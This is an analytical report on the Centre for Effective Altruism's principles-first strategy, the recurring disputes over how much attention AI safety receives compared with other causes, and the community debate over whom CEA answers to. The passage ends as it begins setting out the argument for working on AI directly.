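# The Centre for Effective Altruism's principles-first strategy and the place of AI risk in effective altruism

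## What the Centre for Effective Altruism is and why it had to choose

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most, and the community around that project. In the 2000s, two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, began comparing the cost-effectiveness of charities that fight global poverty, which *Lessons of effective altruism* counts among the movement's founding moments. In 2009 they started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The name "effective altruism" came in 2011. *What’s effective altruism?* (Bauer, 2023) credits it to a group that included both men, and traces part of the inspiration to the philosopher Peter Singer.

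People in EA call the broad problems they work on cause areas. The main ones are global health and development, animal welfare, and the reduction of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Reducing existential risk includes both AI safety (the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI) and work on engineered pandemics.

The reasoning that leads people to fund malaria nets can also lead them to work on AI risk. Someone who refuses to favour nearby strangers over distant ones may also refuse to favour the living over people not yet born. Because there could be a great many future people, even a small cut in the chance of extinction might outweigh a large benefit today, and AI that escapes human control is one possible cause of extinction. In EA, the view that the far future deserves this much weight is called longtermism. Many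 people accept that distant strangers matter equally but reject a later step in the argument. Others support AI safety work without relying on longtermism, because they expect the danger within the lifetimes of people already alive.

AI's rise within the movement was uneven. In EA Survey figures that members cited in 2018, 16% of respondents named AI as their top cause. In 2022, *EA is more than longtermism* looked at grants since January 2021 from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and found that global health and development still ranked first, with AI risk "a closer second". Over the same years, many people from EA took jobs at the leading AI companies.

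### CEA and the organisations around it

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) dates from late 2011, when Giving What We Can and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours needed an umbrella body under which to incorporate, according to Wikipedia's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. It later acquired programmes of its own. CEA runs the EA Global conferences and supports the locally organised EAGx ones. It funds and advises hundreds of local and university groups, teaches introductory courses online, and hosts the EA Forum, where the community does much of its arguing. It also has a team for interpersonal problems in the community and another for communications, and since July 2025 it has included EA Funds, a family of grantmaking funds. At the end of 2025 it had 66 core staff, and its operations that year cost $21.8 million, according to Zach and Oscar (2026), in *Building sustainable momentum*.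 (Zach is Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, and Oscar is Oscar Howie, its chief of staff.)

Three other organisations are relevant here. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to use their careers to tackle the world's most pressing problems. It is now independent of CEA, though it appointed CEA's chief operating officer to its new boards, and in 2025 it shifted its focus towards advanced AI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, provided most of CEA's funding in 2024 through its global catastrophic risks team. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, long housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can as projects. By February 2026, CEA was its only remaining project.

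### The quarrel over the Handbook

An organisation that introduces newcomers to EA has to decide how much attention to give each cause. Well before 2024, critics thought CEA was favouring some causes over others in what it presented.

The best-documented quarrel began on 2 May 2018, when *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* (Dalton, 2018) offered the book as a reference point for people new to the movement. Max Dalton, who worked at CEA, had edited it. One reader commented under the announcement (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2018) that AI filled 45.7% of the pages in the sections on causes, and that the articles on animals and global poverty spent more than half their length on reasons not to choose those causes. The same comment cited the EA Survey, in which about 11% of respondents working full-time at non-profits put AI first and 44% put poverty first. The handbook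 would leave a newcomer thinking that the community had settled on AI, but the survey suggested that it had not.

A second commenter offered a competing count, which sorted the roughly 189 staff of 17 organisations that posted updates in the EA newsletter by their employer's main focus. It put 66% in work on the far future, 22% in global poverty and 12% in animal welfare. By that measure, a book with 45% of its cause pages on AI was roughly representative.

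The counts disagree because they sample different people. A survey gives a casual reader the same weight as a full-time researcher. The staff count, as other commenters soon pointed out, omits people who join Oxfam or a government aid department for EA reasons, as well as the staff of animal groups such as the Humane League. It also put all 21 people at Open Philanthropy under the far future, with the note "mostly", but removing Open Philanthropy altogether only lowers the far-future share to about 61%. Adding the omitted poverty and animal workers could lower it much more. The commenter who made the count doubted that it should decide how to divide up a handbook. That seems right, because with either figure an editor would still have to choose between describing the movement as it is and setting out the causes the editor finds most convincing.

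Another commenter in the thread saw two types of effective altruism emerging, which may explain why people cared so much. In this view, global health and farm animal welfare offer fairly direct evidence and a clear role for donors, while AI and biosecurity rest on more speculative evidence and need people with specialist skills. Others disputed the details, but if the split is even roughly correct, the choice of introductory material affects who stays, as well as what they believe.

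Dalton apologised in part. He called the lack of wider consultation a mistake, promised to label the book as CEA's own project, and had changed its contents by 23 May. He said he had given AI several articles because it was an unusual cause and easier to misunderstand than malaria or factory farming. He also said that the poverty and animal articles followed a common template, which included a passage on why a reader might not support the cause, and that he had not meant this as a way of pushing the long-term future. A year later, *EA Still Needs an Updated and Representative Introductory Guidebook* (2019) argued that the conversation had stalled and tried to restart it.

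CEA eventually conceded more than Dalton had. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we’ve made*, a public list last updated in January 2024, has a section on the representation of causes. There CEA accepts that the 2018 Handbook claimed to represent EA thinking as a whole but "actually represented the views of some of CEA's staff". It lists other cases too:

- EA Global lacked strong content on animal advocacy in 2015 and 2016.
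- From late 2017 to early 2021 the reading list on the homepage of EffectiveAltruism.org covered several longtermist causes but left out global poverty, the community's most popular cause at the time.
- The EA Leaders Forum, a meeting for senior people, drew its guests increasingly from organisations with a longtermist outlook or a focus on catastrophic risk, and kept its name until 2019.
- The In-Depth EA Program, an online course, gave AI safety and biological risk more attention than global health or animal welfare from early 2021 until 2022.

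CEA reports a remedy for each error, such as a panel of advisers from different causes for EA Global since 2018. But the errors mostly favoured the same side, and CEA never says in the section that it gave global health or animals too much room. Five cases over seven years, under several leaders, look more like the steady influence of staff opinion than a series of accidents, although CEA compiled the list itself, which makes it weak evidence of how strong that influence was.

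CEA's regret was also narrower than some critics' objections. CEA said its fault was presenting partial projects as representative, when it should have either made them representative or said plainly that they were not. It did not say that favouring the long-term future was wrong. This left open whether CEA should, in general, make its projects representative or say plainly that they are not.

### The search of 2023

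Two events made the question harder to put off. The first was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's most prominent supporters and was later convicted of fraud by a jury. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reported in December 2023 that the two charities had paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Mintz, a law firm hired by Effective Ventures to investigate, found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. The second event was Effective Ventures' announcement that it would turn its projects into independent organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* confirmed the following month that CEA planned to leave.

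The harm to the movement was real but is easy to overstate. In their March 2025 strategy, Zach and Oscar wrote that EA had spent more than two years in "a defensive crouch", with a damaged brand and stalled growth. But they also thought, based on data that CEA was still collecting, that the community was larger in 2025 than it had been in 2021, before FTX's money and fame enlarged it.

The other event was the surge of interest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT, also in November 2022. AI safety now had its own audience, and it was no longer obvious that the field needed a general movement about doing good to supply it with recruits. Interest in AI safety was also strong within EA. *University EA groups need fixing*, published in August 2023, criticized how little one student group compared causes and offered a theory of why AI safety appealed so strongly to undergraduates.

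Dalton, CEA's executive director since 2019, had left the post in February 2023, and Ben West was running the organisation in the interim. In late April, Zabel, Dalton and Hutchinson wrote in *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director* that they would welcome candidates who wanted significant changes. A new leader might shut down programmes or spin them off, aim for a mass movement or something more selective, or change CEA's name. They also mentioned "focusing on specific cause areas" or, alternatively, promoting general EA principles. They thought much of CEA's past work had been highly effective, but that other approaches, including community building for a single cause, might do still more good.

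Robinson and Howie later wrote that CEA could instead have shut down, split up, changed its name or become an AI organisation. Each option would have had some appeal after FTX. Separate organisations would not have shared one another's scandals. An openly AI-focused CEA would have avoided trouble like that over the Handbook, because people don't expect an AI safety group to give malaria equal space.

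At least one member of the community publicly argued for a step in that direction. *CEA Should Invest in Helping Altruists Navigate Advanced AI* (Leong, 2023) proposed that CEA help altruists work out how to have the most impact while AI capabilities advance quickly. The work was meant to be broader than AI safety and would still have included weighing malaria nets against long-term economic growth.

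By the end of August, the committee searching for CEA's new CEO had received over 400 nominations, approached more than 150 people and taken over 25 applications, according to *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO* (Dalton, 2023). Around 20 applicants drafted a strategic vision. Some proposed fairly radical departures from the status quo, and about half stayed closer to it. Some of the strongest candidates wanted big changes.

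In *Grumpy Squid's quick takes*, a pseudonymous sceptic still expected little to change, because any chief executive would face constraints from trustees, past decisions and above all Open Philanthropy, whose senior grantmaker for the EA community sat on the three-person committee. The point about dependence is fair, and Dalton's numbers do not refute it. But that dependence did not clearly mean CEA would stay the same, because the money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist team, which might have been content with a CEA that concentrated on AI.

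### An earlier meaning of "principles-first"

CEA eventually chose an option called "principles first". The search committee had already used that phrase in April 2023 to describe the approach of one of its advisers, explaining that it meant relatively cause-agnostic.

That December, the EA Infrastructure Fund, a part of EA Funds that pays for community building and research on priorities, published a fuller definition of "principles-first". *EA Infrastructure Fund’s Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (Parikh and Zhang, 2023) defined it as focusing on the community of people who want to improve the world impartially and as much as possible, "without presupposing specific empirical beliefs about the world". Examples of such beliefs included how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive and whether shrimp are sentient.

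The fund had made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million since the start of 2020, to projects as different as local EA groups and AI safety retreats. Its managers repeatedly had to make judgements such as how the value of a longtermist career compares with that of one spent on present-day problems. Parikh, who led EA Funds, could not say clearly what the fund was for. He also feared that the organisations most central to keeping EA going might each decide to work directly on particular causes.

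The remedy was to limit which projects qualified for money. A university EA group or research comparing causes would qualify. An introductory website on AI safety would not, nor would a local group devoted to AI safety or animal welfare. Eligibility for a professionals' group in an American technology hub depended on what its members did. If they mostly discussed AI safety, they should apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, a sister fund for reducing catastrophic risks.

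This is a stricter idea than the one CEA later adopted. Parikh and Zhang used "principles-first" to decide what their fund would stop funding. In his August 2024 statement, Robinson left room for cause-specific work and expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause.

### Main steps from February 2024 to December 2026

- February 2024: Robinson, previously of Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures, takes over as CEA's chief executive.
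- May 2024: CEA receives a grant, $8.95 million after a later revision, that Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism General Support* (2024) places under global catastrophic risks.
- 20 August 2024: Robinson commits CEA to a principles-first approach.
- 28 March 2025: CEA publishes its strategy for 2025 and 2026, built on stewardship and growth.
- 30 April 2025: calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025), in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, announce the merger.
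- 1 July 2025: The merger takes effect, with both organisations still inside Effective Ventures.
- Late 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- February 2026: CEA reports growth of 20–25% in 2025 at every level of engagement with its programmes, and now hopes to leave Effective Ventures by the middle of the year.
- September 2026: Senior US defence officials attack effective altruism by name in the dispute over AI regulation.
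- December 2026: The two-year strategy enters its last month.

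## CEA's case for putting principles before causes

On 20 August 2024, six months into his job as CEA's chief executive, Robinson (2024) wrote in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* that EA was bigger than any one cause, whether AI safety, longtermism or effective giving (donating to unusually cost-effective charities). He valued EA for its question of how best to help others and its tools for answering it.

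He thought CEA had historically worked this way and did not expect big changes. But when he asked longer-serving staff what "principles-first" meant, he found no consensus, so the post is better read as one chief executive's interpretation of the phrase than as a record of settled policy. He also did not argue at length that CEA in particular should do this work. In a footnote, he said only that promoting EA's principles had long been CEA's mission and that CEA already had staff and programmes committed to it. That would make changing course disruptive, but it doesn't show that the course is right. Most of the case therefore rests on the principles themselves and on what a community built around them can do.

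### The four principles

Robinson named four principles that he thinks characterise EA's approach to doing good. Some of the examples below come from his replies to readers.

- Scope sensitivity means letting the size of a benefit count. Saving a thousand lives is a lot more important than saving ten. An animal shelter may care about many species, but Robinson thinks that campaigns to change how companies treat animals probably improve vastly more lives per dollar.
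- Impartiality means not favouring people because they are similar to the giver or close at hand. Robinson's example of a failure is the Gates Foundation's education programme in the United States. He considers it highly data-driven, but suspects that it serves American pupils and not, say, Nigerian ones because Bill Gates lives in America.
- Scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending one's existing ideas. Someone who had raised money for a charity for years would show it by dropping the charity after a good trial found no effect.
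- Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that time and money spent on one thing are not available for another. CEA cut back on meals and snacks at its events because it thought the money could do more good elsewhere.

Robinson applied impartiality only to the resources that people "choose to devote to helping others", so people can still spend money on their own children.

The principles do not determine which cause to prioritize. Two people could hold all four and still disagree about prioritizing AI, because one expects dangerous systems soon and the other doesn't, or because they differ on how much a chicken's suffering matters. CEA can therefore promote the principles without first settling those disputes, but it cannot decide how many conference talks to give each cause from the principles alone.

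### Three benefits and four objections

Robinson claimed three benefits for the approach, one of which is reach. Some people ask how they could do more good with their careers or donations before they care about any particular problem, and he worried that campaigns for single causes would never catch their attention. He said that EA's principles had already led thousands of people to do more good with their work and money, and gave his own route into the field as an example. This shows that the principles attract people, but Robinson offered no comparison with how many people a campaign about malaria or AI would have attracted for the same money.

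He also argued that a community committed to principles can change direction. He credited EA's scout mindset and attention to neglected problems with some of its best early decisions, including its campaigns for farmed animals and work on pandemics and AI safety. Future problems might include how to govern the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), or whether digital minds can suffer. He thought a community devoted only to making AI safe would be much less able to take these on.

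This seems to me the most important of the three claims, but it depends on the community staying willing to change its priorities. A group can say it is open to new ideas while its jobs, friendships and funding all come to depend on one answer. The early successes are some evidence that EA could once notice what others missed, but weaker evidence that it still can, since the people who spotted AI risk early were not yet working in an established field with careers to protect.

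The remaining benefit is that people from different causes learn from one another. Robinson gave the example of AI safety advocates asking experienced animal welfare campaigners for advice on regulation and on pressing AI companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily. He doubted that the two groups would have worked together without EA. He also thought that meeting people with the same values but different conclusions prompts people to question their own choice of cause, in a way that joining an anti-malaria campaign would not. He cited survey data to suggest that this often leads people to change cause.

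Against these benefits he set four reasons for moving resources towards single causes, or for letting EA splinter:

- The community has faults, and he thought that criticisms of its lack of diversity, its echo chambers and its conflicts of interest had merit.
- Connected projects share one another's risks, so that a scandal in one cause can hurt another.
- Some people take the principles too far, fixating on maximising or working themselves into poor health.
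- Certain causes may simply be much more important to work on directly, and an organisation with a single focus can build expertise and relationships that a general one cannot.

Robinson was sympathetic to all four. He answered the criticisms of the community by saying that CEA should improve EA rather than abandon it, and that he knew of no clear alternative community with high impact and no flaws. He added in a footnote that if EA has both faults and potential, the faults may be a reason to spend more on it.

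He did not really rebut the point about narrow focus. If AI matters far more than anything else and little time is left, an organisation could accept scope sensitivity, scout mindset, impartiality and tradeoffs, and conclude from them that it should work only on AI. 80,000 Hours reasoned roughly this way when it turned towards advanced AI in 2025. Howie responded for CEA that 80,000 Hours was putting EA principles into practice, even if CEA might disagree about some particulars. So the principles alone are not enough to choose between CEA's strategy and the opposite one.

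### A place in the portfolio

Robinson was not confident in sweeping claims that either approach was much better than the other. He wrote that organisations such as CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy should try a variety of approaches between them, and that it seemed "extremely likely" to him that promoting EA's principles should be one of them. He thought both approaches should exist, and he would work on the principles-first one.

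This is hard to disagree with, partly because someone could accept it whether they wanted 5% or 95% of all community-building money to go to AI. Robinson acknowledged that people argue about the allocation, but he did not propose one.

The portfolio view does, however, give CEA a reason to differ from other EA organisations. If general work on EA has diminishing returns, an extra year of it is worth more when fewer organisations are doing it. 80,000 Hours had been one of the largest sources of general advice about doing good, and Howie said its shift would leave gaps for CEA to help fill. But if 80,000 Hours was right about AI, the same argument could support CEA following it. How far CEA should follow depends on how much more valuable AI work is and how quickly the returns to it fall, and Robinson did not estimate either.

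### How CEA chooses when it has to

Robinson did not want CEA's work to be "principles only". People in EA are supposed to do good as well as think about it, so CEA has to show newcomers some concrete problems. It also has to choose content for conferences and reading lists, and its events team, which had more capacity than any other in EA, has to decide which outside events to help run. He also wanted CEA to be an ally to specialists in the main causes, including those with no interest in EA, because he feared the community had been too insular and sometimes dismissive of outside expertise.

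AI safety had received the most attention in decisions like these. Robinson did not yet have a clear view of the right balance. He sometimes worried that the emphasis on AI safety could go too far, and he said that CEA would experiment. His post also set out the considerations that shape the balance, which CEA had rarely listed in one place.

The opinions of CEA's staff come first on his list. He wanted staff to think for themselves about causes, and observed that their constant judgement calls influence the programmes. As evidence of their views, he cited an informal, anonymous survey from a staff retreat in April 2023, before he joined. Of around 40 people, 31 responded, and 30 of them answered a question about which causes should be key priorities for EA. They could tick as many causes as they liked, and the median respondent ticked five.

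| Cause | Staff who called it a key priority (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Mitigating existential risk, broadly | 27 |
| AI existential security | 26 |
| Biosecurity, with a focus on global catastrophes | 25 |
| Farmed animal welfare | 22 |
| Global health | 21 |
| Wild animal welfare | 11 |

On these figures, CEA's staff cared about more than AI. More than two thirds supported farmed animals and global health too. Only about six respondents thought that the community was over-prioritising AI safety, and similar numbers thought so of animal welfare and of global health. But the tick-boxes didn't measure how strongly people felt, so someone who thinks AI is ten times as important as malaria would give the same answers as someone who thinks them equal. A separate question gives some idea of strength of feeling, as 13 people agreed that AI was the single biggest issue facing humanity. Nine said that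 they were mostly deferring to others about AI, so the survey partly reflects views that staff had picked up from the people around them.

Robinson also considered CEA's funders, above all the global catastrophic risks team at Open Philanthropy. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, though he did not think CEA had to share all of the team's priorities. He also pointed out that CEA has to do well on the measures its funders care about to be funded again. He was interested in running more events on animals and global health, but expected obstacles. Funders in different causes differ in how much they will pay for community building, and CEA's staff had limited time and, in some cases, lacked interest.

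Respecting a donor's intentions is an ordinary duty for a charity, and Robinson was unusually frank about it. Still, a funder's willingness to pay for conferences is not evidence that its cause matters most. A foundation that needs researchers for a young field may have much more use for a bigger community than one that buys malaria nets. CEA could give more space to AI for that reason alone, even if its staff thought AI and global health equally important. Robinson said he would like CEA to diversify its funding over time "to better reflect a principles-first approach".

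CEA also defers, to some extent, to people who have thought hard about comparing causes, including highly engaged people in key roles at EA organisations and experts on particular causes. Robinson was ambivalent about this. CEA has no deep expertise of its own in cause prioritisation, so deference can be a form of humility, but it can also create an echo chamber.

Robinson's example was the Meta Coordination Forum, which CEA organises. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* describes that year's event as invitation-only and intended for key people in community building, and *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* puts attendance at about 40. The group could not make collective decisions, but CEA surveys the people it invites, and Robinson saw how the surveys and the invitations could reinforce each other. If guests said EA should concentrate on existential risk, CEA could cite their answers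 as a reason to do so and then invite more people who work on existential risk to the next meeting, where a new survey would show still stronger support.

The worry had some basis. The event succeeded the EA Leaders Forum, whose drift towards longtermist guests CEA had already listed among its mistakes. In the survey before the 2023 meeting, respondents on average wanted about 65% of the community's work to be aimed at reducing existential risk, though individual answers varied widely. The survey cannot show whether that average reflects the considered judgement of well-informed people or simply who was invited.

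Robinson decided he did not need to settle how much weight such experts deserve, because the views of staff and funders would lead CEA to emphasise existential risk anyway. In a footnote, he mentioned drawbacks to the groups CEA consults. Experts on cause prioritisation may be people who enjoy esoteric arguments, and highly engaged members have been through a process that selects for agreement with EA's current ideas. But he noted that the groups largely agree.

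One commenter pointed out that this convergence is less reassuring than it seems, because what CEA can get funding for affects who wants to work there, and those staff influence which experts CEA consults. Agreement among three sources is much weaker evidence if one of them helped to choose the others. I think this is right. The shared conclusion could still be true, but CEA should treat the agreement as closer to one opinion than to three.

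### Why CEA does not copy the community's priorities

Robinson rejected the idea of surveying the whole community and dividing CEA's attention among causes accordingly. He argued that this would give equal weight to people who had not thought equally hard about causes, and that people's views on causes change as they stay in EA. It would also mean assuming that CEA exists solely to serve the EA community, whereas he saw its primary goal as having a positive impact on the world.

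A commenter asked whether Robinson was rejecting only a simple headcount or any role for the community's views. He replied that those views, weighted towards people who had thought more about causes, should probably be one piece of evidence among many. He still worried about a self-fulfilling prophecy. If EA organisations run events and fund jobs mainly for certain causes, people who favour those causes can more easily become highly engaged, and CEA would then be consulting opinions its own choices had helped produce.

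The commenter shared the concern but thought it applied more strongly to the alternatives. CEA and its donors can influence engaged members, but CEA's staff, donors and chosen experts were probably selected more narrowly than engaged members as a whole. Robinson's argument against relying on the community therefore applies at least as well to relying on the Meta Coordination Forum. Neither group can give CEA an unbiased view, but a wider consultation would at least include more people whom CEA did not invite.

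### "Team, not its customers"

Robinson's remark that he saw the community as "CEA's team, not its customers" drew the most objections. Arepo, the first critic in the comments, thought it sounded like a way to avoid ever answering criticism from the community. Another commenter, AGB, observed that four of CEA's five main programmes (groups, events, online and community health) work by serving the community, often with services that are free or hard to get elsewhere. CEA does this to improve the world, but businesses also serve people for a further purpose, profit, and we still call those people customers. AGB compared members to a church's parishioners, and said that if CEA would not support the community in this way, it should change its name.

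A former CEA employee found this confusing because the organisation is named for effective altruism, not effective altruists. Its purpose is to advance an idea, whereas a club for pensioners exists to help its members.

Someone from Lightcone, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied that much of CEA's power comes from being seen as the community's representative, and that the community gave it that power on the condition that CEA act on its behalf. The commenter considered donors a much less important stakeholder, arguing that the labour of people who have organised their lives around EA is worth far more than CEA's budget, and that a small share of the community could easily pay for a basic leadership organisation.

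Another participant thought this argument was stronger for some programmes than for others. A university usually has room for only one healthy EA group, because the supply of interested students is limited, and it makes sense to have a single main online forum. When CEA fills such a position, it keeps others out and so owes the community something in return. Anyone may organise a rival conference, however, so CEA should be freer to run EA Global as it sees fit, provided it cooperates with people who want to hold their own events alongside it. The Lightcone commenter, who had helped to found EA Global, answered that CEA took over the earlier EA Summit from an organisation called Leverage because both sides wanted one central annual conference. The other participant conceded that this history could change the conclusion.

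Robinson replied by suggesting that they set the metaphor aside, since it had caused confusion, and said that treating people as teammates meant listening to them closely. Most of CEA's impact comes through the community, he wrote, and its members mostly want what CEA wants. But CEA ultimately hopes to benefit other people, such as children who would otherwise die of malaria, or the victims of a future catastrophe. It therefore judges its conferences mainly by results like career changes, and uses attendees' satisfaction as an input. He thought that EA organisations had sometimes lost sight of this while FTX's money was plentiful, and had spent too much on pleasing the community.

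A member of CEA's Forum team gave the 2023 redesign of the EA Forum as an example of satisfaction and usefulness diverging. Most of the community's feedback was negative, but new users whom the team interviewed overwhelmingly liked the redesign. The team kept it because it made the site easier for newcomers.

But the critics were mainly asking whose judgement about doing good should count when donors, staff and members disagree. As one of them pointed out to Robinson, they weren't upset about snacks and web design. A member who wants more attention for global poverty may share CEA's aim but think CEA is wrong about how to achieve it. Robinson's distinction between impact and satisfaction doesn't address this disagreement, because both sides are arguing about impact.

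Even so, the critics did not show that CEA should allocate its attention by survey. An organisation can owe people reasons and a fair hearing without owing them the outcome they would vote for. The comparison with a team supports at least a duty to give reasons and a fair hearing, since teammates normally expect an explanation for decisions that affect them.

### Whether the principles are too vague

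Arepo made the more basic objection that CEA had stated the same principles for years, and that repeating them gave no reason to expect it to do better. Arepo found the principles vague and called them "applause lights", meaning phrases that invite approval without committing anyone to anything. To Arepo, recognition of tradeoffs sounded like something that happens anyway, and scope sensitivity seemed to be part of impartiality. Arepo also objected that nothing on the list helped a reader predict what CEA would do.

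Robinson answered that many people had already explained the principles in depth, and that it is possible to follow one without another. He gave the Gates Foundation's work on American schools as an example of scope sensitivity without impartiality, and animal shelters as an example of impartiality without scope sensitivity. Arepo was unconvinced by the second example, since favouring pets and other visible animals looks like partiality. Robinson agreed that careful thought and attention to tradeoffs may seem trivial, but said that most of the world still badly underuses them. A principle is meant to guide action, and it can do that without being surprising.

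He seems to me to have the better argument about whether the principles mean anything, because a philanthropist who took all four seriously would give away money very differently from most. Arepo's point about prediction is harder to answer, and Robinson's own post supports it. When Robinson explained how CEA divides its attention between causes, he wrote about staff, funders and experts. A reader would have had a good chance of predicting that AI safety would get the most attention by knowing where the money came from, but could not have worked it out from the four principles alone.

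A supporter of the post argued that a clearly stated direction was an improvement in itself, because CEA and EA had lacked one since Dalton stepped down. On this reading, CEA was moving from sending as many people as possible into high-priority causes to finding people who could become deeply committed to the principles. That would be a real commitment, though Robinson did not describe the change that way.

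Another reader asked how CEA had chosen its list of principles, which was shorter than the one on effectivealtruism.org and left out "collaborative spirit." After FTX, some people also found it odd that the list omitted honesty and integrity. Robinson meant his list to capture what is distinctive about EA, and he had explained in a footnote that integrity was extremely important to him but that many other communities would embrace it too.

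Arepo most wanted transparency. Robinson replied that transparency is a means to an end, and that organisations may reasonably differ on how much they need. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, depends on openness to earn their trust. A group conducting private political negotiations or handling dangerous biological information could do harm by publishing everything. Within CEA, he thought that the goals and results of programmes should be public and that reports to the community health team should stay confidential. Conference admissions fell in between, because too much detail would help applicants game them. He accepted that CEA should communicate more, and said the main obstacle was a lack of staff time.

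Arepo had asked for things like a breakdown of CEA's funding and conference budgets, the reasons for changes to the Forum, and an account of how CEA weighs longtermist causes against others. These were not requests for confidential reports, and they have little to do with biosecurity secrets. Arepo also drew the opposite conclusion from the GiveWell example, arguing that outsiders have more need to see CEA's reasoning because its results are harder to measure than those of a charity that distributes nets.

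Robinson's test of distinctiveness makes sense for defining EA but is less suitable as a guide to how CEA should behave, because an organisation can owe people honesty and openness whether or not those virtues are distinctive to its movement. He made roughly this distinction himself when he said that the principles describe what CEA wants to achieve and that transparency is part of how it does so. But many of his readers wanted to know how CEA pursues its goals.

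### Principles-first becomes a strategy for growth

Seven months later, CEA published its plan for the next two years. Robinson and Howie (2025), in *Stewardship*, put the principles-first commitment at the top and this time named the alternative they rejected. CEA would promote EA's principles "rather than becoming an AI org" or reorganising itself around any other specific cause. They described this commitment as doubling down on the status quo.

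The newer element was stewardship. Robinson and Howie wrote that before Robinson led CEA, it had concentrated on providing infrastructure and support. It would now take more responsibility for how EA as a whole was doing. It would set common goals, coordinate different organisations, and provide things that benefit everyone but that nobody in particular has to supply, such as a good public reputation. They distinguished stewardship from ownership. CEA did not want to be EA's only leader, and it would welcome competitors who ran good forums and conferences. But if something needed doing and nobody did it, CEA's staff should feel responsible for making sure it happened.

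The dispute about customers influenced the document. In it, CEA promises to collaborate closely with the community and says that helping the community will nearly always be its best way of doing good. CEA also repeats that it exists to serve the world and not the EA community, and warns that it will accept friction with members when it thinks the greater good requires it.

The plan had four parts:

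- Growth. CEA had deliberately put growth aside in 2024 while it hired staff and cut costs. It would now try to increase the number of people at every level of engagement, by expanding conferences and courses, starting new programmes and helping other organisations to grow.
- Reputation. CEA thought that EA had invested too little in explaining itself and had let critics define it. It would build a larger communications team and speak more to people outside the community.
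- Funding. Dependence on Open Philanthropy and on Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its grants, left many organisations exposed to the decisions of a single source. CEA would help EA to find more donors and would give effective giving a more central place in its culture.
- CEA itself. It would leave Effective Ventures, hire more people, find new funders of its own and improve how it measures its results.

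Growth was central to the strategy. Robinson and Howie believe that EA's principles are the best available guide to doing good, and that it is therefore good for more people to use them. They also hoped that growth would show funders and the public that EA had recovered from FTX. But they did not want growth regardless of the risks, among which they listed scandals, bad actors and a decline in the quality of the community's thinking.

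The case for growth drew partly on interviews with prominent people in EA and on discussions at the Meta Coordination Forum, whose guest list had worried Robinson the previous August. Robinson and Howie reported a consensus at the forum that higher growth would be good. People who build communities for a living are well placed to judge whether a community can grow, but they are also the people one would most expect to favour growth.

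The reasons for seeking new donors had changed too. In 2024 Robinson had wanted more varied funding so that CEA's work would better reflect its principles. The 2025 plan instead cites the shortage of money for good projects and the danger of relying on one funder. New donors might still make CEA's mix of causes less dependent on a single team at Open Philanthropy, but only if they care about other causes. A second large donor worried about AI would make CEA's funding more secure without changing its balance of causes.

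One commenter saw a tension between growth and principles, because people who truly share a set of principles are scarcer than people who like one of the causes, and a movement that grows quickly has less time to teach newcomers its way of thinking. A strongly committed community may also have less need to be large. But the commenter also noted that if AI safety keeps drawing people away from general EA work, EA has to recruit faster to stay healthy. A CEA employee replied that many people who would like EA's principles have never heard of them, and cited a study of New York University students suggesting that more than five times as many were sympathetic to EA as were both sympathetic to it and familiar with it. The study is evidence of an untapped audience, but it doesn't show whether an organisation can teach that audience well while growing, which was the harder part of the objection.

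Another commenter followed the links on CEA's websites to see how a newcomer might learn why some causes get more space. Someone starting from effectivealtruism.org could reach CEA's own site and from there a page about how CEA selects content. But the explanation that staff opinion, funders and chosen experts shape the selection appeared only in Robinson's Forum post, which CEA's website did not link to. The commenter thought CEA was repeating its old mistake of favouring some causes without telling readers. A CEA employee acknowledged the comment and asked which points mattered most, but did not resolve this one in the exchange that followed. This seems to me one of the easier criticisms to act on, because Robinson had already written the explanation and CEA needed only to put it where newcomers would find it.

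An episode in 2026 showed how CEA could act as a steward of EA without owning it. Manifund, a funding platform, gave a role with influence over finance and philanthropy to someone who had been in prison for financial crimes committed at FTX. Robinson publicly criticised the decision on CEA's behalf. He wrote that "nobody runs EA, including CEA", and that Manifund was free to choose its own staff. But he also said that CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes for the foreseeable future, for example by denying it recruiting booths at events. CEA has no authority over other EA organisations, but it runs the main conferences, so its disapproval can still have practical consequences for them.

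By early 2026, Zach and Oscar were calling the recommitment to principles the first major strategic decision of Robinson's tenure. After growth of 20–25% in 2025, they aimed for 10–15% at each level of engagement in 2026 so they could spend the year preparing for something larger. *CEA is growing again* likewise says CEA will lay the foundations for a "step-change" in EA's growth from 2027. As of early December 2026, CEA does not appear to have published a strategy for 2027 or later. According to the progress report, the main focus will be growth in the later stages of engagement, because people at those stages are already doing good, while newcomers might only do so eventually. The report doesn't suggest reopening the choice between principles and a single cause.

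## The case for working on AI directly

In a 2024 post, Robinson accepted that some causes may be much more important to work on directly, but he left open whether AI is one of them. Many people in EA think it is, starting from the same principles that CEA promotes. Seven months after the post, 80,000 Hours reorganised its work around that conclusion.

### The argument from urgency

Broken into steps, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

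1. People who want to help others should be impartial, care about scale, and put their limited time and money where they expect it to do the most good.
2. AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work may well arrive within about a decade.
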